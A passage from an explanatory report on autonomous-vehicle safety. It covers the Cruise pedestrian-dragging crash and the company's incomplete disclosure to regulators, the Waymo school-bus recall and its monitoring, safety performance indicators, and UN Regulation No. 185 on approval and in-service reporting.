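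On a freeway at night, $q$ might be 1 in 100. Pulling over could then be the right choice after scraping another vehicle, but it would still be hard to justify after hitting a pedestrian. The taxiing aircraft could just halt, but no single stopping rule is safest for a car in both places.

### What Cruise could have done, and the cost in blocked roads

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". A hazard analysis did not have to foresee the unusual sequence with the Nissan. Engineers could have assumed that the car had hit a person and asked where that person might be. One obvious answer is under the car, so the car should not pull over until somebody has checked.

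Test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5 and 39 percent.

Several measures could have prevented or shortened the dragging. The effects and costs in this table are estimates from the timeline, not test results.

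| Measure | Likely effect on 2 October | Cost in blocked roads |
|---|---|---|
| Design-time: treat a person under the car as a case to analyse after any collision | A rule against moving while a struck person is unaccounted for | None from the analysis; the rule closes a lane after some collisions |
| Design-time: check lane edges in the map | Taxi recognises that it is already in the outermost lane | None |
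| Operation-time: detect contact beneath the car | Taxi stays put, or stops sooner | Cars stand over harmless debris until someone looks |
| Operation-time: hold still until a remote operator confirms | Taxi stays put if the operator understands the scene | Minutes per collision, longer if staff are busy or the connection fails |
| Operation-time: safety driver in the car | Driver prevents the second movement | Little, but every car needs an employee |

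Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly. If the cars had waited in place only after collisions, they would have blocked traffic little more than they already did. At the 1.28 crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo's cars, a five-minute wait after each crash would block a lane for about six minutes per million miles. Even with ten times as many minor bumps, the total would be about an hour. Stopping whenever the software is uncertain about anything would be much more disruptive, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

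Asking a remote operator would have helped only if the car had waited for an answer. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one of them described the woman on the hood and audible bumps, but Quinn Emanuel could not interview the contractor to verify this. The investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw, according to Fortune (2024). The first clip the team received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A remote operator would also have needed live views around the car and instructions to keep it still when unsure.

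Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander did, and the responders who arrived eight minutes after the crash asked the remote staff to keep the taxi in place. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation and keeping a safety driver as two ways Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely.

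### Arguing for a strategy outside the operating domain

Researchers at the University of York have set out how developers can examine a fallback before release. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, ask for a safety case with two main branches. One argues that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, and the other that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. The second branch needs three supporting claims:

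- The system recognises when it is leaving its domain.
- It follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe there.
- It remains safe during every transition across the boundary.

The guidance calls this a minimum risk strategy, and it does not have to involve stopping. For example, a submersible that sinks too deep can rise, and a satellite that loses contact can turn its panels to the sun and listen for commands. Developers have to identify the hazards outside the domain, justify the strategy in light of those hazards and verify that the system carries it out.

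Cruise's taxi was on a permitted street at a permitted speed, so a conventional description of its domain would have placed it within that domain. A developer using SACE could instead define normal driving to require that nobody is in contact with the car. Any collision with something that might be a person would then put the taxi outside its domain until someone had ruled out such contact.

Checking the first claim would have exposed the blind area around the car. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to check whether the system recognises the boundary of its domain accurately and on time, and whether it maintains that recognition for long enough. They suggest that if detections come and go, the system should be treated as outside its domain for a minimum period. Cruise's software tracked the woman only intermittently and held its first stop for 0.05 seconds. A one-minute minimum would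 have given the remote staff time to look.

To support the second claim, Cruise would have had to justify pulling over after every type of collision, including those whose location the software misjudged. Hawkins and colleagues also ask developers to record which risks each group will accept, because the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people exposed to it. In this crash, the woman under the taxi bore the risk of a maneuver meant to clear the lane for the traffic behind it.

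Following the SACE guidance would not have guaranteed that developers considered the possibility of a person under the car. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the conditions they can imagine outside the operating domain, and they limit SACE to work done before deployment. But the first edition appeared in July 2022, more than a year before the crash, and considering what could happen outside the domain makes such a case harder to overlook.

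### How incomplete disclosure weakened supervision

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that after the impact the taxi had moved with the woman apparently beneath it. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise chose to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in meetings with the mayor's office, the California DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and immediately asked about the taxi's second movement.

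Cruise also gave regulators incomplete accounts. An analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, declared in a filing (CPUC, 2023) that Cruise had told her the taxi stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, but Cruise's written reports after one day and ten days left out the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

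Regulators can restrict a fleet only if they know what its cars have done. An official who believed that the taxi had braked and stayed still would have mainly blamed the hit-and-run driver and had no reason to ask whether hundreds of other cars might also pull over with someone underneath. Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

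The DMV received the video ten days after its first meeting with Cruise and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. If the 950 cars with the affected software each drove 100 miles a day, they covered about two million miles in the three weeks between the crash and the suspension. By Cruise's estimate, the chance of another such collision in that time was between 2 and 18 percent.

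The department gave two reasons for the suspension. The cars' behaviour raised doubts about whether they could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and the omission made it harder for the department to evaluate them. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It paused driverless operations everywhere on 26 October and filed a recall on 2 November. Cruise said the taxi would have stayed still with the new software, but this claim covers only the case that engineers already knew about.

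The utilities commission later imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise also paid the woman $8 million to settle, according to SFist (2024). NHTSA's order of September 2024 added a $1.5 million penalty and two years of closer supervision. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its mileage by zip code, software changes, traffic violations and the safety measurements it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service.

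Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission concerns a written report, not the meetings with regulators, but it makes the firm's more innocent explanation harder to accept.

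Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The DMV's order supports this only in part, because the cars' behaviour was a separate ground for suspension. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

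## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: field monitoring and a software fix

In 2025, Waymo's cars were making a milder version of the Cruise taxi's mistake, moving beside stopped school buses when they should have stayed still. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and traffic has to wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. Many of the Waymo cars slowed or stopped as required, then drove on with the arm still out. Waymo reported no collisions, but Austin's school district described one case in which a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

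### From the first reports to the recall

Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, using cameras on all 519 of its buses. Waymo gave its own chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall notice it filed with NHTSA, the federal regulator.

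| Date | Event | Who detected the problem or acted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release it later blames; most of the fleet has it by mid-September | Nobody notices a problem yet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo traces to the release | Waymo's field monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | NHTSA, after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo decides on an urgent fix | Waymo's engineers, after such events became more frequent |
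| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the whole fleet | Waymo |
| 20 November | Austin reports five violations since 5 November | Bus cameras |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | Waymo's Safety Board |
| 11 December to 14 January 2026 | At least five more violations in Austin | Bus cameras and the school district |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked | NHTSA |

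Field monitoring, which clause 13 of ISO 21448 calls for, found the problem. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo finished updating the fleet 56 days later. It took 38 days to find the cause and decide to act, six to get the fix into the first cars and 12 to extend it to the rest. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in those 56 days, based on the regulator's estimate of two million miles a week.

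NHTSA learned of the problem from the press. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off. This happened on 22 September, the same date as the event that Waymo's monitoring found. They may be the same event, although Waymo gives no location and says its car slowed, not that it stopped. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but an illegal pass without a crash can go unreported. Based on the fleet's mileage, the agency concluded that there had very probably been other cases.

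### A rule against blocking the bus

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The priority-vehicle rule predated the release, but according to Waymo it had not caused this behaviour before.

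On this account, the gap was in the specification. The cars evidently recognised the buses, since they slowed for them. But Waymo's engineers had written two rules that can conflict beside a stopped bus, and had not ensured that the duty to wait always took priority. The fix gave it priority. In ISO 21448 terms, the wrong priority order was the functional insufficiency, and the situations in which the software mispredicted what the bus would do were the triggering conditions.

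Some incidents do not fit this explanation. Atlanta's district dates its earliest case to May, three months before the release. Austin's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some cars had not stopped at all before passing. Waymo traced 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. These numbers could differ because not every incident leads to a citation, but there was probably more than one cause.

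Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that in early November Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September event an "edge case". By then the company had already decided on the fix. The conflict between the two rules may have been unusual, but stopped school buses are a predictable part of American traffic.

### Violations after the fix

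Waymo told Austin's school district on 5 November that the updates were in place. The five violations that the district reported two weeks later are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Stronger evidence comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, which lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the video from 19 December, in which a car slows without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it. Children were visible in seven of the 22 incidents that Austin's cameras had recorded by then.

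In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns, which suggests it suspected that its cars did not always recognise a bus's signals. A parking lot test can check this, but it involves too few encounters to show that violations have become rare. If each car encountered a bus once a minute, the session produced 480 encounters. Cars that wrongly pass 3 buses in 10,000 would have only a 13 percent chance of committing even one violation in that many encounters. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations afterwards.

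Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. That may be true, since Austin's cameras still catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. The company's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall notice contains no figures for checking the comparison.

Austin's police made their own comparison between Waymo and human drivers. About 98 percent of the people cited in the autumn did not receive a second citation, while Waymo had 24 citations. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. Also, if 7,000 citations were distributed at random among half a million drivers, more than 98 percent of those cited would not receive a second one. The police have a better argument: Waymo can correct all its cars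 at once, so if its violations continue, the most likely reason is that the correction was incomplete.

### The answer from a remote worker

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin to pick up students. An empty oncoming Waymo car stopped first, and three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another vehicle followed it.

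The NTSB's record therefore confirms press reports that a remote worker misjudged the scene, but it does not explain why. Investigators have not yet published what the worker could see, how long they had to look, or whether the other traffic made the bus seem inactive. The prompt also combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. Someone with a poor view of the lights could answer "No" and mean only that they saw no lights.

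Two measures failed in this case. The software's perception could not identify the signals reliably enough for the car to act without human help, and the person who was supposed to make up for that limit made the wrong decision. Nothing in the record suggests that the rule about priority vehicles was at fault, so the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have stopped the car from passing the bus.

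Waymo could make such errors less likely by releasing the car after a worker's "no" only if the car's own sensors or a second worker agreed. A "yes" from one worker would be enough to keep the car waiting. This would add little delay, because a school bus usually moves on within a minute or two. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

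### A majority of an unpublished number

The recall query of 6 November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is redacted in the public version of the agency's filing.

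Without the total, we can't rule out that the fix helped a lot, even if the majority of incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before the update was complete and 25 in the following year. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. Waymo's claim of improvement and NHTSA's finding could therefore both be correct. However, a recall is supposed to remove a defect, so the remedy could still be inadequate after a large reduction in incidents.

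The most important missing figure is how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each car. Peña said in January 2026 that the company handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). The calculations below assume 3,000 encounters per school week, which is only a guess consistent with that statement.

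To claim fewer than 1 violation per 10,000 encounters with 95 percent confidence, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or three times 10,000 by the failure-free formula used for test mileage. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten school weeks. After the update, the cars had at least five violations in Austin alone over roughly six school weeks, a period with about 18,000 encounters nationwide. That is nearly 3 violations per 10,000 encounters, and any violations elsewhere would raise that rate.

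Waymo's record since March looks much better by the same method. Schools were open for about 24 weeks between then and the query, which implies some 72,000 encounters, and there were no citations. If every violation led to a citation, the true rate would very probably be below 0.4 per 10,000 encounters. But a citation requires a bus with a camera, a contractor who selects the recording and a police officer who agrees. If only one violation in five is cited, the lack of citations supports an upper limit of 2 per 10,000. The 22 September event that Waymo's own monitoring found did not lead to a citation either.

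### Safety performance indicators

Under UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, a measurement like violations per 10,000 encounters is called a safety performance indicator (SPI) when it is tied to a claim in the safety case. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that SPIs are used to assess whether the assumptions behind a claim hold. The company sets a threshold for each SPI, and a value beyond it puts the claim in doubt.

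An operator could attach several indicators to the school-bus hazard, each aimed at a different possible gap.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Where the data comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits until the bus's signals are off | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters | Bus cameras and reviewed recordings |
| The software does not treat waiting as blocking the bus | Share of stops in which it determines that it is in the way | The car's logs |
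| The car detects active signals | Share of active signals it missed | Recordings that people have labelled |
| Remote workers judge the signals correctly | Share of answers that a second reviewer finds wrong | Stored prompts and video |

The second indicator would have reacted fastest to the August release because it changes whenever the software makes the wrong determination, even if the bus leaves before the car moves. The first changes only after an actual violation, but it can still give an early warning. If the true rate were 1 per 10,000, four or more violations in 10,000 encounters would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so four would be a reasonable alarm threshold. If the violations behind Waymo's 12 citations had been evenly spaced, the fourth would have come around 9 October, three weeks before the company decided on the fix.

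Cars cannot measure all of these indicators by themselves. A car that does not detect a bus's flashing lights will not record its own violation. For such cases, Schubert and colleagues suggest substitutes that the car can measure, such as the weather, the time of day or disagreement between networks. Austin's cameras were on the buses and had no connection to Waymo's software, so they recorded passes whether or not the car had detected anything.

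Crossing a threshold should lead to a change in the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats evidence from the field as the main source for improving the argument and requires that no invalid argument be in force after deployment. Taken literally, this requirement is very demanding. Once Waymo knew about the defect, it could no longer soundly claim that its cars wait for school buses, yet it took until 17 November to correct every car. While engineers work on a fix, a company can keep its argument valid either by adding a temporary measure or by withdrawing the cars from the situations in which the claim fails.

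### Restricting where the cars drive

Austin's school district demanded that Waymo suspend service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had suspended service during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Hafezizadeh said Waymo "disagreed" with the district's demand.

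Waymo responded differently when its cars drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and entered planned work zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

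| | School buses | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| Production dates of the recalled system | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | March 2022 to May 2026 |
| Restriction while engineers worked | None on record | Freeway driving, from the day after the May events |
| First event named in the filing to the fix in every car | 56 days | 79 days |
| After the fix | More violations within a month | More construction-zone entries within five months |

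A restriction of this kind narrows the ODD. Engineers define the ODD before release, but narrowing it in response to an event on the road is an operation-time measure. The company can act quickly because it does not have to know the cause of the problem first. From 19 May to 25 June, when Waymo began to resume freeway driving, the restriction protected road workers from a defect that engineers were still investigating.

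Narrowing the ODD also has side effects. Trips that would have used a freeway move to city streets, which have more pedestrians and school buses. The restriction Austin proposed would have covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so many riders would have switched to human-driven cars, which crash more often than Waymo's. These side effects may explain why Waymo accepted one restriction and refused the other. Waymo could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as routing cars away from bus stops at pickup times or having them wait behind every stopped school bus until it left.

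Waymo's software remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other freeway hazards and made the car slow down if it might be inside one. The company also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more. Every car had the software by 29 June, but it did not prevent the construction-zone entries that led the California DMV to ban the cars from freeways in November. Waymo itself decided when the earlier restrictions could end. This time, the DMV will review evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on freeways, according to CBS News. Meanwhile, Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

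### Fast updates and repeated tests

A company that finds a dangerous defect wants to correct it at once, but each correction could introduce another defect. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on this conflict in DevOps, a way of working in which the people who develop software and those who run it release changes in quick succession and learn from each one. Safety is a property of the whole system, so in principle engineers have to analyse how each release affects all of it, including the hardware.

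Updating a safety case can take up to two weeks for a bug fix, according to one source in the review, and Nouri and colleagues expect a new feature or a wider ODD to take longer. The Chinese developer AutoX said efficient testing tools let it update its software within two days. Waymo updated its first cars six days after its decision, although it may have done some of the testing earlier.

Two weeks of safety-case work would have delayed the school-bus fix by eight days. At the rate of 12 citations in 50 days, about two more violations would have occurred during the delay. At least five violations occurred in Austin alone after the update, so a delay would have been worthwhile if more analysis had uncovered the remaining causes. The analysis might have missed them, because tests built around the known defect would probably not have covered other causes. Waymo could have gained more time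 by finding the defect sooner, since most of the 56 days passed before its decision on 30 October.

The August release shows the danger of too little testing more clearly than the November fix does. A change to prediction altered how the cars behaved beside school buses, and Waymo discovered this while they were operating on public roads. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes an analysis of each update's effects, followed by new simulation and scenario tests. A test with a simulated bus that keeps its stop arm out for a minute would be easy to repeat before every release, but it would have revealed this defect only if the simulated bus also triggered the wrong prediction.

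Nouri and colleagues describe two ways to try new software in real traffic before full release. In canary testing, a small part of the fleet gets the new version. In shadow mode, the new version runs in the car without controlling it, and engineers compare its decisions with those of the version driving the car. At the assumed 3,000 encounters a week, twelve citations in seven weeks are about 6 violations per 10,000 encounters. At that rate, a canary test on a tenth of the fleet would have had about a 30 percent chance of producing a violation in two weeks. Shadow mode across the whole fleet would have had about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one wrong decision in the same period, with no risk to children. But the cars would need enough computing power to run both versions, and engineers would have to find the wrong decision among many harmless differences.

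Another approach in the review is a contract that fixes in advance what each component may rely on from the others. If the contract requires the planner to keep the car stopped beside active bus signals whatever the prediction software reports, a change to that software cannot override the requirement, and engineers have less to retest. Nouri and colleagues, some of whom work at Volvo Cars, found few peer-reviewed studies of such methods. They also found no source that disputed any of the proposed solutions, probably because few people have tested them rigorously.

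A contract between software components would not have prevented the January violation if the planner relied on a remote worker's answer that the signals were off. Prompts, camera views and staff instructions can change what a car does, as code can, and a company may be able to revise them without a software release. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how it designs and initiates changes to its remote assistance interface. If Waymo split its prompt into two questions, it would have good reason to test the new wording on recordings of stopped school buses before workers used it in live traffic.

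## UN Regulation No. 185: approval before release and reporting afterwards

NHTSA learned from the press that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, and no federal law had required the agency to approve the cars before they went into service. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted two instruments that address both gaps. Under them, a manufacturer justifies the safety of an automated driving system (ADS) before release and reports on it afterwards.

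### Two instruments and a disputed date

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement on type approval, in which an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer needs only one approval for all of them.

Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 contains largely the same requirements for members of a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China, which do not take part in the system of mutual recognition. The GTR has no legal force of its own. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members should start a process to write all or part of it into national law, and any member that decides it cannot must explain why to the forum in writing.

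Each country still decides whether a type-approved car may drive itself on its public roads, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The formal notification of Regulation No. 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, by contrast, estimated that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month. No authority can issue an approval under the regulation until it is in force. The GTR needed no waiting period because the June vote established it.

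### The five duties

The most detailed public accounts of the requirements come from the law firm Sidley Austin, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry association. Both describe the draft GTR of early 2026. Before the vote, the drafters amended rules on fallbacks and data recording and made many editorial changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

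| Duty | What the manufacturer has to do | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run a process for controlling risk throughout the product's life, with regular audits | Both |
| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains, and keep the argument valid | Both |
| Credible tests | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulation can be trusted | Design-time |
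| Data recorder | Store safety-related data from each car in a form that investigators can retrieve | Operation-time |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Investigate occurrences on the road, report them and act on the findings | Operation-time |

A safety management system sets out who is responsible for safety, how staff assess risks, how the company controls its suppliers and how it uses information from vehicles in use. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan before the Tempe crash, and an audit would have exposed this. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous car. The Alliance objects that rules about internal processes set no minimum level of safety, and that the draft did not specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need.

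In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the ODD and argues that the system meets the performance requirements within it. The general standard is the safety level of a "competent and careful human driver". The more specific requirements include these:

- The system's driving must not cause a collision.
- The system must obey the traffic rules of the place where it operates.
- It must respond appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably.
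- After a collision, the car must remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move.

The last rule would have prohibited the Cruise taxi's second movement. The Alliance objects that the rule seems to assume such agents are always nearby, and a car that has scraped a barrier on an unlit freeway might indeed be safer if it moved to the shoulder. The second and third requirements can conflict, as they did when Waymo's software treated waiting for a school bus as blocking it. A manufacturer therefore has to decide which requirement takes priority in each situation and defend that choice in the safety case.

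The manufacturer has to show how well its simulation results match reality, and the authority assesses the simulation tools as well as the results. The draft also covered the qualifications of individual staff, which the Alliance considers far too prescriptive. An authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, though the GTR leaves this to each country.

The data recorder lets an investigator check the manufacturer's account of a crash against data that is in a standard format and protected against manipulation, but it cannot prevent the crash. Monitoring has a more direct safety purpose. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2025 paper on the UN's assessment method, describes it as a way to get an early indication that a system is responding differently than expected from its pre-release assessment.

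### What a manufacturer has to report

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three levels of reporting in the draft.

| Report | What it covers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Critical occurrences, including collisions | Promptly after the occurrence |
| Short-term report | Critical and significant occurrences | Soon afterwards |
| Periodic report | Broader trends in operation | At regular intervals |

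The draft's thresholds for injury and damage depend on whether anyone needed medical attention and whether a vehicle had to be towed. The guidance's list of reportable occurrences also includes failures to meet the performance requirements and cases where a system does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. The UN text calls this state a "mitigated risk condition", which implies less risk reduction than "minimal".

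The regulation makes obeying traffic rules a performance requirement, so illegally passing a stopped school bus appears to be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The American crash-reporting order does not require such a report. But a manufacturer can report only the violations its monitoring detects.

The Alliance thinks the thresholds are too low. Someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy might count as injured, and a harmless bump can cause minor sensor damage that leaves an automated car undrivable. The reporting workload still seems manageable. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have two or three crashes a week that people would normally report to the police. Even with ten times as many scrapes, there would be about 26 cases a week. The Alliance's statistical argument is stronger, because counting tow-aways would make automated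 cars look worse than human-driven cars with the same damage.

### From an injury to a change in the safety case

Suppose the Dutch authority has approved a robotaxi that also operates in a Norwegian town. According to the safety case, the car stops for people who direct traffic at school crossings. One morning, a parent steps into the road with a flag, wearing an orange jacket instead of the usual yellow vest. The car brakes late and knocks him over at walking pace, and he goes to a clinic with a sprained wrist.

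1. The car stays where it is until a police officer tells it to move, and its recorder keeps the data from the collision.
2. The man needed medical attention, so the manufacturer notifies the authority promptly.
3. Engineers find that the software classified him as an ordinary pedestrian waiting at the kerb. They search the fleet's recordings and find three late stops in 400 encounters with volunteers in unfamiliar clothing. The short-term report includes this finding.
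4. The finding contradicts the safety case, whose evidence came from tests with yellow vests. The manufacturer narrows the ODD to keep its cars away from school crossings at the start and end of the school day.
5. Engineers retrain the detector and repeat the tests with many kinds of clothing. The authority reviews the revised safety case and may test the new version itself.
6. The manufacturer reopens the routes gradually and includes the number of encounters and late stops in its periodic report. By the failure-free formula, it needs about 3,000 encounters without a late stop to claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong.

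If the manufacturer did too little, the Dutch authority would have the main responsibility to act. Under the 1958 agreement, the country that granted an approval must ensure that non-conforming vehicles are corrected, and can withdraw the approval. A country that finds a problem notifies the one that granted the approval, and can prohibit the sale and use of the vehicles on its own territory if they threaten safety. One difficulty is that every car in this example matches the approved type exactly, so the authority would have to conclude that the type itself no longer meets the requirements.

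Norway would have less influence over the investigation, even though the injury happened there. Paragraph 17 of the regulation covers the powers of approval authorities. When Switzerland asked about it, Britain's representative answered that it applies only to the authority that grants an approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Authorities in other countries would therefore have to rely on the Dutch investigation or use their national powers over who may operate on their roads.

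Withdrawing an approval could also affect other vehicles, because the same safety management system may support several approvals. Industry associations have asked what happens to the other certificates if an authority challenges one of them.

### Separating approval from supervision

In this example, the Dutch authority has to judge whether its own approval was sound. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, proposed that a separate in-use regulator make that judgement.

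A separate in-use regulator would have no earlier decision to defend, but it would need full access to the safety case to know which assumptions to check. Splitting the work could also delay a response if each organisation waited for the other.

A target for rare events is of little use to a regulator monitoring vehicles in operation while fleets are small. It takes 30 million event-free hours to support a target of one hazardous event in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would need about eight years to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about ten months. For a small fleet, the regulator has to use warning signs that occur more often.

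According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission has tested how well two such signs distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 study. Given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the gap to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous 88.3 percent of the time and the time remaining before a collision does so 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The data comes from human drivers, so a regulator would still need to check whether the same signs predict crashes of automated cars.

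Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the Secretary of State responsible for both authorising vehicles and regulating them in use. How separate these functions are in practice depends on how the government divides the work among its agencies. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation and fine a company. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The Act's safety standard, based on careful and competent human drivers, resembles the UN's. The law commissions whose work led to the Act had consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer than the average driver. According to the report published by the Scottish Law Commission, some respondents thought all three were too low.

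### The EU, China and the United States

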